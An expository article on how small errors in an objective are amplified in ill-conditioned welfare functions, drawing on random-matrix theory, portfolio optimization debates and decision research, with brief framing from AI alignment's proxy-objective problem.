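# Ill-conditioned welfare functions and the amplification of small errors in an objective

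## How an error in the objective moves the best choice

A welfare function assigns each possible choice a number, with higher numbers for better choices. Economists use such functions to compare tax systems, and engineers use the same idea to build machines that act by maximizing something. In practice nobody can write down the exact function, so people optimize an estimate that is slightly wrong. How far this error moves the best choice depends on the shape of the true function near its peak. A small error moves the choice only slightly if the peak is sharp, but can move it far if the top is a long, nearly level ridge. Mathematicians call a function ill-conditioned when its peak is sharp in some directions and nearly level in others.

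Much of the recent interest in the problem comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, use the term "alignment problem" for the gap between what people want from a system and the proxy objective it learns from. Their main example is a self-driving car. The true objective is safe and comfortable driving, which nobody knows how to express as a formula, so engineers train the car to imitate human drivers. A model can then score better at imitation by predicting trajectories on wide roads more accurately, even though it handles rare hazards worse.

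*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers a trained agent that optimizes a nearly correct copy of the function by which people value states of the world. It asks how far off the agent's choices are and how much people lose as a result. The research note *Formalizing the fragility of values* observes that the answer varies. Putting a minus sign in front of the objective is a tiny edit with the worst possible result. But if the values resemble a convex loss function (roughly, a bowl with one lowest point), a small change in the parameters moves the optimum only a little, by an amount that can be worked out with calculus.

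### The true objective and the proxy

A household divides $2,000 a month among restaurant meals, takeaway meals and everything else. Its choice, x, is a pair of numbers, the amounts it spends on restaurants and on takeaway in units of $10, and the remainder goes to everything else. The true objective, U(x), measures how good the month is for the household. Suppose that U peaks at the true optimum, x*, where the household spends $120 on restaurants and $120 on takeaway.

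The household follows a budgeting app that maximizes a proxy objective, U(x) + e(x), where e is the error. The *value error* is the size of e(x) at a given choice. The *slope error*, g, is the gradient of e at the true optimum x*, which measures how fast the error changes as spending moves away from x*. An app that overrates every budget by 50 points has a large value error but no slope error, and it still recommends the right budget. An app that overrates each additional restaurant meal has a slope error and will recommend too many restaurant meals.

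### Slopes, curvature and eigenvalues

The gradient of U is the list of its slopes, one for each number in x. At a peak in the interior of the available choices, every slope is zero, since otherwise a small move would increase U. Curvature is the rate at which the slopes change. With two variables there are four second derivatives, which form a matrix called the Hessian. Its off-diagonal entries give the change in the slope for one good when spending on the other changes. Second derivatives are negative at a maximum, so H is defined here as the Hessian with its sign reversed, which makes the curvature at a peak positive.

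Let the household's H have the rows (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505). The curvature is 0.505 for restaurants and for takeaway, so the objective isn't flat in either good alone. But the two are near substitutes, so the off-diagonal entries are large. If the household raises spending on both equally, the money comes out of rent and groceries, and the curvature in that direction is 1. If it raises one and cuts the other by the same amount, the curvature is only 0.01, and the household hardly notices the change.

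These two directions are the eigenvectors of H, the directions in which multiplication by H only stretches or shrinks a vector. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue, λ. Multiplying (1, 1) by H gives (1, 1), so λ = 1, and multiplying (1, −1) by H gives (0.01, −0.01), so λ = 0.01. Because H is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the curvature in any other direction lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue is a *stiff direction*, and one with a small eigenvalue is a *flat direction*. The *condition number* is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, which is 100 here.

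### The derivation

The app chooses the point x̂ at which the proxy's gradient is zero:

∇U(x̂) + ∇e(x̂) = 0

Write δ = x̂ − x* for the *displacement*, the gap between the chosen point and the true optimum. Close to x*, the slopes of U change in proportion to the distance moved, so

∇U(x* + δ) ≈ ∇U(x*) − Hδ = −Hδ

because ∇U(x*) is zero at the peak. If the slope of the error hardly changes over the same distance, ∇e(x̂) ≈ g. Substituting both into the first equation gives −Hδ + g = 0, and therefore

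δ = H⁻¹g

The app keeps moving until the downward slope of the true objective U cancels the upward slope of the error. Where U is nearly flat, it has to move a long way before the slopes cancel.

The *welfare loss* is U(x*) − U(x̂). In a second-order expansion around x* the linear term drops out, again because the gradient there is zero, and what remains is

loss = ½ δᵀHδ = ½ gᵀH⁻¹g

Along a single eigenvector with curvature λ, the matrices reduce to ordinary numbers. The shift is g/λ and the loss is ½λ(g/λ)² = g²/(2λ). The losses along different eigenvectors add up. Halving λ doubles the shift, which alone would quadruple the loss, but it also halves the loss from a shift of any given length, so overall the loss doubles.

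Spokoiny (2025), in *Sharp bounds in perturbed smooth optimization*, proves that the shift formula is exact when the true objective is quadratic and the error is linear (he minimizes instead of maximizing, so his signs are reversed). The same proof shows that the change in the proxy's value between the two points is also ½gᵀH⁻¹g. So as the app moves from the true optimum to its own, its score rises by exactly the amount that the household loses, and someone who watches only the score won't see the loss.

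### A worked example

Suppose the app rates takeaway correctly but overrates each extra $10 of restaurant meals by 0.141 points. This error splits along the two unit eigenvectors into a slope error of 0.1 in the stiff direction and 0.1 in the flat one.

| Direction | Curvature λ | Slope error g | Shift g/λ | Loss g²/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of meal up together (stiff) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
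| Restaurants up, takeaway down (flat) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 |

The app recommends about $191 for restaurants and $50 for takeaway, and the amount for everything else falls by about $1.40. The total for eating out is almost exactly right, but the split between restaurants and takeaway is badly wrong, even though the app's only mistake was about restaurants. Error along the flat direction accounts for 99% of the loss of 0.505.

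### Absolute amplification and the condition number

A slope error shifts the best choice in a given direction by the error divided by λ, the curvature in that direction. The condition number doesn't determine the size of this shift, because it is only the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. With curvatures of 100 and 1, the condition number is 100, but slope errors of 0.1 produce shifts of only 0.001 and 0.1. With a curvature of 0.01 in both directions, the condition number is 1, the best possible value, but the same slope errors produce a shift of 10 in each direction.

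The condition number does measure amplification if the size of the error is tied to the stiffest curvature. Suppose the slope error is a tenth of the slope U has one unit away from its peak in the stiff direction. The slope of U there equals the largest eigenvalue, so the shift in the flat direction is a tenth of the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, which is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Any argument that a large condition number leads to large errors of choice, such as one based on condition numbers growing with dimension, needs a link of this kind between the errors in the objective and the curvature.

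The condition number also depends on units. If we measure movements in the flat direction in hundreds of dollars instead of tens, the curvature and the slope error there both become 1. The condition number falls from 100 to 1, but the shift is now one unit, which is still $100, and the loss is still 0.5. A claim that a welfare function is ill-conditioned is therefore meaningful only if its author specifies how to measure distances between choices.

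### What the formula assumes

The derivation needs an interior optimum. A household that ideally spends $30 on takeaway cannot cut it by $70, and the app would stop at zero. *Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Nonlinear Programming* (Pacaud, 2025) reviews what happens with and without such limits. Without them, the implicit function theorem guarantees that the optimum moves smoothly with the objective as long as H is invertible, which rules out directions with no curvature at all. When limits bind, a theorem that Fiacco proved in the 1970s gives a similar guarantee under three conditions. The objective must have curvature in every direction the binding limits leave free, the binding limits must be independent of one another, and relaxing any one of them must improve the outcome. Pacaud warns that this last condition is unlikely to hold in practical problems, where limits switch on and off.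 When it fails, the optimum still moves continuously under a somewhat stronger curvature condition, but its path can have kinks. Limits can also cap the damage outright. *Perturbation Analysis of Optimization Problems* (Bonnans and Shapiro, 2000) covers the theory at book length.

Spokoiny's bounds show that the error must also be small relative to the curvature. In one dimension, his condition amounts to requiring that the third derivative of U times the predicted shift be at most three eighths of λ. This means the curvature must not change much over the predicted shift. The true shift is then at most four thirds of the predicted one. In the worked example, the third derivative can be as large as 3.75 in the stiff direction but only 0.000375 in the flat one, so the limit is 10,000 times stricter in the direction where the predicted shift is large.

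The bound is tight. If U is a cubic whose curvature decreases at that maximum rate in the flat direction, the app moves 13.3 units instead of 10. If the curvature decreases a third faster than that, the proxy's peak disappears and the formula no longer predicts where the app goes. The prediction of 10 is therefore much less reliable than the prediction of 0.1, and it can be too low.

A further assumption is that the error has no important curvature of its own. Spokoiny handles the general case by replacing the curvature of the true objective with that of the proxy. Suppose the error bends upward with a curvature of 0.005 in both directions. In the stiff direction, the proxy's curvature falls from 1 to 0.995 and the shift barely changes. In the flat direction, it falls from 0.01 to 0.005, the shift doubles to 20, and the loss rises from 0.5 to 2. An upward bend of more than 0.01 would leave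 the proxy with no peak in the flat direction. A downward bend reduces both the shift and the loss. With a downward bend of 0.01, the shift in the flat direction falls from 10 to 5 and the loss from 0.5 to 0.125.

Everything above concerns errors that are smooth and small near the true optimum. Cross and colleagues study agents whose values agree with people's on nearly every state of the world but may differ by any amount on the rest. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings and values three of the settings exactly as people do. People assign 0 to the fourth, in which two trains collide, but the agent assigns it 1 and so chooses the collision. They prove that if people regard no state as perfect, a proxy this bad exists even when the agent may disagree with people about only one state. The slopes and curvature at the true optimum give no information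 about such an error, and a sharply curved peak does not protect against it.

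## The case that high dimension amplifies small errors

The household in the example chooses two numbers. An investor may choose among a thousand stocks, and a government that sets taxes and benefits affects thousands of separate things that people care about. On one view, size alone makes small errors in such objectives dangerous. Put as strongly as possible, the argument is a chain of five claims:

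- Welfare depends on many quantities at once, so H is a large matrix. (Assumption, though few would dispute it.)
- H looks like a matrix with random entries. (Assumption. This is the random-matrix null model, a baseline for when nobody knows the real structure of H.)
- Large random matrices have very small eigenvalues. (Theorem, but only for certain kinds of random matrix.)
- The optimizer's choice shifts in each direction by the slope error divided by the eigenvalue. (Theorem, close to the peak.)
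- Part of the slope error lies along the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. (Assumption.)

If all five hold, small errors in the objective cause large changes in what the optimizer does. The theorems show how large the consequences would be if real objectives looked random, but only measurement can settle whether they do.

### Square random matrices

If the entries of a random symmetric H are independent normal draws, about half of its eigenvalues are negative, so H describes a saddle instead of a peak. We can avoid this by modeling the loss of welfare from its peak as a sum of squares. Suppose there are n choices and n considerations, and each consideration contributes half the square of a weighted sum of the displacements. If G is the matrix of weights, with one row per consideration, then H = GᵀG, which never has a negative eigenvalue.

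The singular values of G are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalues of H are the squares of these values. If κ is the condition number of G, its largest singular value divided by its smallest, then the condition number of H is κ².

If the weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, κ grows in proportion to n. Alan Edelman proved in 1988 that the expected value of ln κ approaches ln n + 1.537 for large n (Finch, 2015, *Condition Numbers of Matrices*), so a typical κ is about 4.65n.

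| Choices n | Typical κ of G | Typical condition number of H |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47 | 2,160 |
| 100 | 465 | 216,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,650 | 2 × 10⁷ |

Individual matrices vary widely around these values. John von Neumann and his colleagues, who introduced random test matrices in the 1940s to study the solution of large systems of equations, guessed that κ averages about n and is almost certain to be below 10n. Later proofs, which Edelman and Rao review in *Random matrix theory* (2005), show that κ is below n only about 2% of the time and below 10n about 80% of the time. Its average is infinite because matrices with a smallest singular value near zero are just common enough to dominate it. The limiting distribution quoted in Edelman and Sutton's *Tails of Condition Number Distributions* implies that the median is about 3.7n and that one matrix in fifty has κ above 100n, which gives H a condition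 number above 10,000n².

The small eigenvalues arise because choices can substitute for one another. Restaurants and takeaway had a flat direction because one could replace the other. With many choices, a mixture of all the others can replace any one of them. Each column of G lists the effects of one choice on the n considerations and has length about √n. The other n − 1 columns span every direction except one, so some mixture of them matches the column except for an error in that direction, which is a standard normal draw. At n = 1,000, the column is about 32 units long, and the mixture typically matches it to within one unit.

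The result doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Sah, Sahasrabudhe and Sawhney (2024), in *On the Spielman-Teng Conjecture*, consider square matrices with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1 whose extreme values are about as rare as a normal variable's, such as entries of +1 or −1 chosen by coin toss. They prove that when ε is small, the smallest singular value falls below ε/√n with probability almost exactly ε, as it does for normal entries, plus a term that shrinks exponentially with n. The extra term covers cases such as a coin-toss matrix with two identical rows.

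Dividing H by n makes the average curvature 1. After this scaling, at n = 1,000, the largest eigenvalue is about 4 and the smallest is typically about 2 × 10⁻⁷. In a direction with curvature 1, a slope error of 0.001 moves the optimizer's choice by 0.001 units and lowers welfare by half a millionth of a unit. In the flattest direction, the same error moves the choice by 5,000 units and lowers welfare by 2.5 units. These numbers hold only if welfare stays quadratic over all 5,000 units, and Spokoiny's condition makes that a very strong assumption for a direction this flat.

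They also describe the worst direction. If the slope error instead concerns only one choice, the loss is g²/2 times n, divided by the square of that choice's leftover number. The median of a squared standard normal is about 0.45, so the typical multiplier is 2.2n, or 2,200 at n = 1,000. Because a Gaussian matrix has no preferred directions, the same holds for an error in any direction that is independent of H. This multiplier is far below the condition number of 2 × 10⁷, but it still grows with every added choice.

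Finch, by contrast, concludes from the same theorem that random dense matrices are well-conditioned, because κ grows only linearly with n. That is reasonable for numerical analysts, whose computers carry about 16 decimal digits. They lose about four of these digits when the condition number is 10,000. At n = 1,000, they lose fewer than four digits solving equations in G and about seven solving equations in H. But nobody knows a welfare function to 16 digits. People who know its slopes to within 1% have two digits to lose, and they would lose three solving equations in H even at n = 10.

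### More considerations than choices

The results for square matrices depend on having exactly as many considerations as choices. Suppose instead that there are d choices and m > d considerations, and let γ = d/m. Dividing by m to keep the average curvature at 1 gives H = GᵀG/m. A mixture of the other d − 1 columns now approximates a given column of G less closely, because the part it can't match has m − d + 1 components instead of one.

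If d and m grow together with γ fixed below 1, the eigenvalues of H settle into a band from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)². Marchenko and Pastur found their distribution within this band in 1967, and Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, note that in the limit no eigenvalue falls outside it. The condition number of H therefore approaches

((1 + √γ)/(1 − √γ))²

and stops growing. With d = 500 and m = 1,000, the band runs from 0.086 to 2.91 and the condition number is about 34. With five million choices and ten million considerations, it is still about 34.

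The average loss depends on the mean of 1/λ. *Moment Bounds for Condition Numbers and Singular Values* (Sarkar, Khare and Srivastava, 2026) uses the fact that, along any fixed direction u, uᵀ(GᵀG)⁻¹u is one divided by the sum of m − d + 1 squared standard normal draws. This expression has mean 1/(m − d − 1), so the mean of 1/λ is exactly m/(m − d − 1), which tends to 1/(1 − γ). A similar calculation shows that the mean of 1/λ² tends to 1/(1 − γ)³, whose square root is the typical length of the shift. The table compares the average loss and the typical shift with those for an objective that has curvature 1 in every direction.

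| γ | Condition number of H | Average loss, multiplied by | Typical shift, multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 1,440 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.99 | 158,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

At γ = 0.5, an error in the flattest direction causes almost 12 times the welfare loss it would at curvature 1, but an error in a random direction causes only twice the loss on average. If every choice has its own independent slope error, the squared errors add up, so the total expected loss rises in proportion to d even when H is perfectly conditioned. The welfare at stake presumably rises with d as well.

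Small problems behave in the same way. In *Condition Numbers of Gaussian Random Matrices*, Chen and Dongarra prove bounds for matrices of every size and use them to show that a matrix with ten rows and five columns has a probability below 6 × 10⁻⁷ of κ exceeding 100. With five rows and five columns, the probability is about 8% by Edelman and Sutton's formula, so five extra considerations make severe ill-conditioning almost impossible.

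Until recently, most results of this kind concerned probabilities and expected logarithms, which give little information about averages. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the mean and all higher moments of κ stay bounded as the matrices grow, provided γ approaches a value other than 1. At γ = 1 they all diverge. The moments can also be infinite even when extreme values are rare. Sarkar and colleagues construct a continuous distribution with tails no heavier than a normal variable's for which every moment of κ is infinite. Their theorem allows weights that are correlated across choices, but only if the covariance matrix of the weights is well-conditioned. An objective with near substitutes built in, like the household's, can violate that condition.

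Their result for γ above 1 doesn't show that an optimizer is safe from small errors either, because it covers only the nonzero singular values. When there are more choices (d) than considerations (m), H has at least d − m zero eigenvalues. Welfare is flat in those directions, so in the quadratic approximation any slope error along them moves the choice without limit.

So in this model, H becomes ill-conditioned when there are too few considerations relative to choices, not simply when there are many choices. A defender of the view can reply that it is easy to add choices without adding many considerations. If the household's app sets a budget for each restaurant in town instead of one for all of them, it adds dozens of choices but hardly any considerations, and γ rises towards 1 or beyond it.

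### Independent curvatures and sequences of choices

Ill-conditioning can also arise when choices don't interact at all. Suppose H is diagonal and each curvature is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The largest of n draws is close to 1. The smallest is below t with probability 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ, so its median is about 0.69/n. The typical condition number is therefore about 1.4n, or 1,400 for a thousand choices. Any distribution with a positive density at zero gives growth at least this fast. But if no curvature can fall below 0.1, the condition number never exceeds 10. The average loss also grows much more slowly than the condition number. In the uniform case, the mean of 1/λ grows like ln n, which is about 7 at n = 1,000.

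Some random matrices are much worse conditioned than square Gaussian ones. Finch reports a theorem of Viswanath and Trefethen about triangular matrices with ones on the diagonal, independent standard normal entries below it and zeros above. Their κ grows like 1.306ⁿ, so with 100 choices κ is about 4 × 10¹¹ and the condition number of H is around 10²³. Such a matrix describes a sequence of choices in which each consideration depends on one new choice and all the earlier ones, with weights that don't shrink for older choices.

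Under the null model, the condition number can thus stay constant, grow in proportion to n or n², or grow exponentially, depending on which random matrix stands in for H. Edelman and Rao warn against confusing a random matrix with a typical one. They call random matrices very special, and more predictable the larger they are. Choosing one to model welfare means making a substantive claim about how choices and considerations relate.

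### Errors in the curvature

The results above leave out the error's own curvature. Let E be the matrix of second derivatives of the error, without the change of sign used for H, so that a positive E bends the proxy upward. The slope of the error at displacement δ is then g + Eδ. Setting the slope of the proxy to zero gives −Hδ + g + Eδ = 0, and therefore

δ = (H − E)⁻¹g

In the household's flat direction, where λ = 0.01, an upward bend of 0.005 in the error doubled the shift. Upward and downward bends don't cancel out on average. If the bend is equally likely to be +0.005 or −0.005, the loss is either 4 times or 0.44 times what it would be with no bend, and the average is 2.2 times.

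When only the slope contained errors, a large condition number was harmful only if the size of the error scaled with the largest curvature. That assumption is easier to defend for errors in the curvature, since the same survey or data set usually supplies all the second derivatives. Edelman and Rao show that a small relative error in a matrix can become a relative error in its inverse that is larger by a factor of the condition number. In the worst case, the proxy loses its peak once the error curvature reaches the smallest eigenvalue of H, which is 3% of the largest curvature if the condition number is 34 and one part in 20 million if it is 2 × 10⁷.

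Even when γ is fixed, an objective with more choices tolerates less error in each second derivative. An objective with d choices has d(d + 1)/2 distinct second derivatives, about half a million for d = 1,000. Suppose each has an independent normal error with standard deviation s. By the semicircle law, which Bandeira and colleagues state for symmetric random matrices, the largest eigenvalue of the error matrix E is then close to 2s√d, or about 63s. If γ = 0.5, the smallest eigenvalue of H is 0.086, so the proxy is sure to keep its peak only if s is below about 0.0014. At s = 0.02 the proxy loses its peak, because E bends it upward by about 1.3 in some direction where H has a curvature of only about 1. An error of 0.02 is small next to the average curvature but about as large as the typical interaction between two choices in this model. As d grows, the tolerable error shrinks in proportion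 to 1/√d, even though the condition number of H stays at 34.

### Portfolio optimizers as error maximizers

Finance has the longest experience with this problem. In the model that Harry Markowitz published in 1952, an investor chooses portfolio weights w to maximize

μᵀw − ½A wᵀΣw

where μ lists the expected returns of the assets above the return on cash, Σ is the covariance matrix of the returns and A measures dislike of risk. The objective is quadratic with H = AΣ. An error in the expected returns adds a linear term, so the formula δ = H⁻¹g is exact.

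Suppose A = 3 and an investor can buy two stocks, each with a volatility of 20% a year, but overestimates the first stock's expected return by one percentage point. If the returns are uncorrelated, the investor puts an extra 8% of wealth into that stock, and the mistake costs as much as losing 0.04 percentage points of certain return a year. If the correlation is 0.95, the condition number rises from 1 to 39, and the investor puts an extra 85% of wealth into the first stock and takes 81% out of the second, if necessary by selling borrowed shares. The cost is then about ten times as high, at 0.43 percentage points a year.

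Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that many professional investors ignored mean-variance optimization, despite its theoretical appeal, because it tends to maximize the effects of errors in its inputs. Without constraints, he argued, it can do worse than splitting the money equally among all the assets. He still preferred it to many ad hoc methods and recommended adding constraints and prior information. Kritzman dismissed the thesis as hype in 2006, and Michaud replied in *Comment on: Kritzman* (2019).

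*Can Optimizers Think*, from Michaud's firm New Frontier Advisors, explains the mechanism. The optimizer overweights assets with high estimated returns, low estimated risk and low or negative estimated correlations, including assets that appear to have these features only because someone misjudged them. The textbook chapter *Error Maximization* adds that spreading money over more asset classes does not average the errors away and usually makes them worse. Cornuéjols, Elçi and Patil (2024), in *Addressing Estimation Errors on Expected Asset Returns through Robust Portfolio Optimization*, call it well known that errors in expected returns have an extreme effect on the basic model's performance.

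Ill-conditioning distorts the direction of a portfolio as well as its size. *Geometric insights into robust portfolio construction* (2021) describes a theorem that bounds the angle between the forecast returns and the chosen weights, treated as vectors, by a function of the condition number of Σ. With a condition number of 1, the angle is zero and the investor holds more of whatever has the higher forecast. With a condition number of 39, the angle can reach 72°. The same bound applies to the angle between a slope error and the shift in weights it causes, so the weights that change most may not be those of the assets the investor misjudged.

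Lopez de Prado (2016), in *Building Diversified Portfolios that Outperform Out-of-Sample*, traces the instability to the covariance matrix Σ and calls it "Markowitz's curse". Correlated investments raise the condition number of Σ, and when that number is high, a small change in any entry produces a very different inverse. The calculation is therefore least stable for investors whose assets move together, who most need to diversify carefully. Minimizing risk alone, without return forecasts, helps but doesn't solve the problem, because the optimizer still has to invert Σ. Adding assets makes it worse, because many more covariances then have to be estimated from the same price history.

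The Marchenko-Pastur law shows how bad this last effect can be, and because it applies here to the estimates themselves, it doesn't require assuming that welfare looks random. Suppose 500 assets are truly uncorrelated and equally risky, so that Σ has a condition number of 1. An investor who estimates Σ from 1,000 independent observations gets a matrix with eigenvalues between 0.086 and 2.91. The apparent flat directions are noise, but the optimizer moves along them as if they were real, and the investor bears the true risk. On average, the loss from errors in the expected returns is then 1/(1 − γ)³ = 8 times what it would be for an investor who knew Σ, where γ is the ratio of assets to observations. With 550 observations, the factor is above 1,000.

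Lopez de Prado illustrates the effect with ten simulated assets and a modest condition number of 151. An optimizer that minimizes risk, with no short sales allowed, puts 93% of the money into five assets and nothing into three others. His method divides the money between groups of similar assets without inverting the covariance matrix, and it puts 63% into its five largest holdings. The two portfolios have nearly the same measured risk, with standard deviations of 0.449 for the optimizer's and 0.464 for his. In further simulations, his method had lower variance on data not used to build either portfolio, even though the optimizer minimizes only variance. In *Overcoming Markowitz's Instability with the Help of the Hierarchical Risk Parity (HRP)*, Lipton, Antonov and Lopez de Prado (2024) later derived formulas for the noise that an estimated covariance matrix adds to the weights, and found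 less noise with his method than with Markowitz's.

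## The case that flat directions do little harm

Lopez de Prado's two portfolios had very different allocations but almost equal measured risk. Defenders of optimizers regard that as normal. A direction is flat because the options along it are nearly equally good, so an optimizer that moves far along it loses little. They think people who worry about amplification should focus on the results rather than the choices.

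Near substitutes are the standard example of a flat direction. The budgeting app's 10-unit shift from takeaway to restaurants lowered the household's welfare by only 0.5 points. A shift of the same length in the stiff direction would have reduced it by ½ × 1 × 10² = 50 points.

### Kritzman's two cases and Michaud's reply

Mark Kritzman, a founding partner of the investment research firm State Street Associates, made this argument for portfolios in *Are Optimizers Error Maximizers?* (2006), concluding that investors lose little from small errors in their estimates of return and risk. If assets have similar expected returns and risks, small errors can change the weights a lot, but the wrong portfolio has nearly the same distribution of returns as the right one. If the assets are dissimilar, one mix is clearly best, and small errors barely change the weights.

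Kritzman and his co-authors later repeated the argument in *Error Maximization*, where they call it a fallacy that optimizers are hypersensitive. They consider optimization reasonably robust, especially for dividing money among broad asset classes.

The 2006 paper rests on two examples. One divides money among eight country indexes with nearly identical expected returns, and the other among four indexes with very different estimates. In his 2019 reply, Michaud calls both examples stylized and unrealistic, and argues that the optimizer does badly even so.

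He treats Kritzman's estimates as the true values, simulates 60 months of returns from them, and runs the optimizer on only those returns. He then scores the resulting portfolio using the true values and averages the scores over many simulations. The table gives the annualized utilities for the eight-country case.

| Risk aversion | Best portfolio, true values known | Equal weights | Optimized on 60 simulated months (average) |
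|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.0 |

The numbers are consistent with a utility equal to expected return minus risk aversion times variance, in percent, so a point is worth about one percentage point of certain return a year. At risk aversion 1, an investor who ignores the data and splits the money equally loses 0.3 points, while one who optimizes on five years of data loses 2.0. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk, is 37% for the best portfolio, 35% for equal weights and 30% for the optimized ones. For the four-index case, Michaud reports without figures that the optimizer's average utility drops substantially, to near that of equal weights, which counts against Kritzman's claim about dissimilar assets.

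An investor can lose 2 points by confusing country indexes with nearly identical expected returns, probably because the indexes aren't near substitutes. Holding several of them reduces risk. Suppose each index has a volatility of 22% and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. An equal split among the eight has a variance of 2.7%, and a single index has a variance of 4.8%. At risk aversion 1, an investor who puts everything into whichever country looks best loses about 2.1 points, even if all eight expected returns are the same. The objective is flat enough that equal weights do well, but an optimizer with bad enough estimates produces weights far outside the flat region.

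The estimates in this test have large errors, whereas Kritzman's argument was about small ones. With a volatility of 20%, five years of returns leave a standard error of about 9 percentage points on an asset's expected annual return. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, had already objected to tests of this kind. They argued that equal weighting appears to win only because researchers estimate expected returns from short rolling samples, which often yield implausible forecasts. With longer samples, they found, optimized portfolios usually do better than equally weighted ones. In a 2025 restatement under the same title, Kritzman and colleagues blamed the practice of extrapolating from five years of returns, the same length as Michaud's simulated samples.

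Even with fifty years of returns and a constant expected return, the standard error is still 2.8 percentage points. Kritzman seems right that small errors among similar assets do little damage, but investors who rely on past returns alone seem to make large errors, as Michaud argues. Both men have a commercial interest in the answer. Michaud is chief executive of New Frontier Advisors, and he cites his own "Michaud optimization" as an example of the refinements that optimizers need. The restatement of Kritzman's case appeared on the website of State Street, the financial company whose research arm he helped to found.

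### Flat maxima in decision research

Psychologists encountered flat objectives decades before this dispute. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) examined experiments in which researchers pay volunteers for accurate answers, hoping to motivate them. They remarked that researchers had rediscovered flat maxima "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times", and they set out to treat the problem more generally.

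In one example, a volunteer has to decide which of two objects is brighter. She estimates the probability that the first is brighter, and answers "first" if it exceeds a cutoff p. A correct answer earns one cent and a wrong answer earns nothing. If all probabilities between 0 and 1 come up equally often, her expected earnings are ½ + p − p² cents per trial. The best cutoff is ½, which earns 0.75 cents. A cutoff of ¼ or ¾ is a large mistake, but it still earns 0.69 cents, only 8% less.

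The 8% makes the maximum look flatter than it is. Someone who flips a coin earns 0.5 cents on average, so skill can add at most 0.25 cents, and a cutoff of ¼ loses a quarter of that gain. Winterfeldt and Edwards suggest losses could instead be measured as a share of this possible gain. If a wrong answer cost a cent instead of nothing, the coin-flipper would earn zero, and the same cutoff would lose 25% of the best possible earnings. Any claim that a mistake loses only a few percent of welfare also depends on where the scale's zero is set.

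Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, used the flat maximum to explain why crude formulas predict so well. One of his data sets covers 90 graduate students in psychology at the University of Illinois. The task was to predict their first-year grades from ten variables, such as test scores and ratings by their peers. These were the correlations between predicted and actual grades:

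| Method | Correlation with grades |
|---|---|
| Human judges (average) | 0.33 |
| Random weights with the right signs (average) | 0.51 |
| Regression weights, tested on new data | 0.57 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 |
| Best weights for these 90 students, chosen in hindsight | 0.69 |

Weighted sums of the same variables tend to rank people similarly. Even if X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. Dawes notes that this requires the weights to have the right signs and the variables not to be negatively correlated with one another.

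Flatness explains why equal weights come fairly close to the best ones, but they beat regression because the data were scarce. The Illinois study had nine students per variable, and Dawes says regression needs at least 15 or 20 observations per variable to do better than equal weights. In another of his data sets, with 861 psychiatric patients and 11 test scores, regression reached 0.46 on new data and equal weights reached 0.34. In Michaud's eight-country result, likewise, equal weights did slightly worse than the true optimum but better than the estimated one.

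Some researchers called this insensitivity a curse because it kept them from telling competing models apart. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) instead treats it as an advantage, because if several models perform about equally well, people can choose the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to use.

### Near-rational behavior

In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen called behavior "near-rational" if it falls short of the best choice but leaves the person only slightly worse off. According to the permanent income theory, people should base their spending on what they expect to earn over the long run, so a temporary rise in income should hardly affect it. In *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption*, Cochrane (1989) calculated what a consumer would lose by instead spending exactly what came in each quarter.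 The loss was typically less than 10 cents to $1 per quarter.

Economists often test the theory with much finer distinctions, such as whether people adjust their spending when they hear about a raise or when the first larger paycheck arrives. On his website, Cochrane puts the cost of waiting for the check at a few cents. He proposed treating any pattern of behavior with a trivial cost as within the theory's margin of error, which he calls "economic standard errors". Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, every choice within √(2c/λ) of the optimum costs less than c, so this margin is widest in the flattest directions. In the working-paper version, he adds that small transaction and information costs could explain why the theory fails tests on aggregate US data.

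These small amounts depend on those aggregate data. A country's income per person is much steadier than most households' income, and the loss grows with the square of the deviation. A household whose income varies ten times as much around its long-run level would lose a hundred times as much by spending all its income as it arrives, up to $100 a quarter instead of $1.

### What each side holds fixed

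For Cochrane's consumer, the volunteer with the wrong cutoff and the admissions formula with equal weights, the researcher picks a departure from the optimum and calculates the resulting loss. None of these examples shows how far an optimizer would move from the optimum if someone gave it a slightly wrong objective. The amplification argument starts from the wrong objective, so the size of the departure has to be derived too.

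When λ is small, a fixed displacement d along an eigenvector causes only a small loss, ½λd², but a fixed slope error g causes a large one, g²/(2λ). The table shows both losses for the investor with two stocks from the discussion of portfolio optimizers, in percentage points of certain return a year. It first holds fixed the trades he made at a correlation of 0.95, and then the error that led to them.

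| What is held fixed | Uncorrelated stocks | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement: 85% of wealth into one stock, 81% out of the other | 8.3 | 0.43 |
| Slope error: one stock's return overestimated by one point | 0.04 | 0.43 |

Kritzman can point to the row for displacement, where similarity between the stocks makes the loss from the same trades almost 20 times smaller, and Michaud to the row for slope error, where similarity makes the loss from the same error about ten times larger. Both rows follow from one formula. Since δ = H⁻¹g, the loss can also be written as ½gᵀδ, or half the slope error times the shift it causes. A large shift causes little loss if it comes from a tiny slope error. But for a given slope error, the loss rises in proportion to the shift, and flatness increases the shift.

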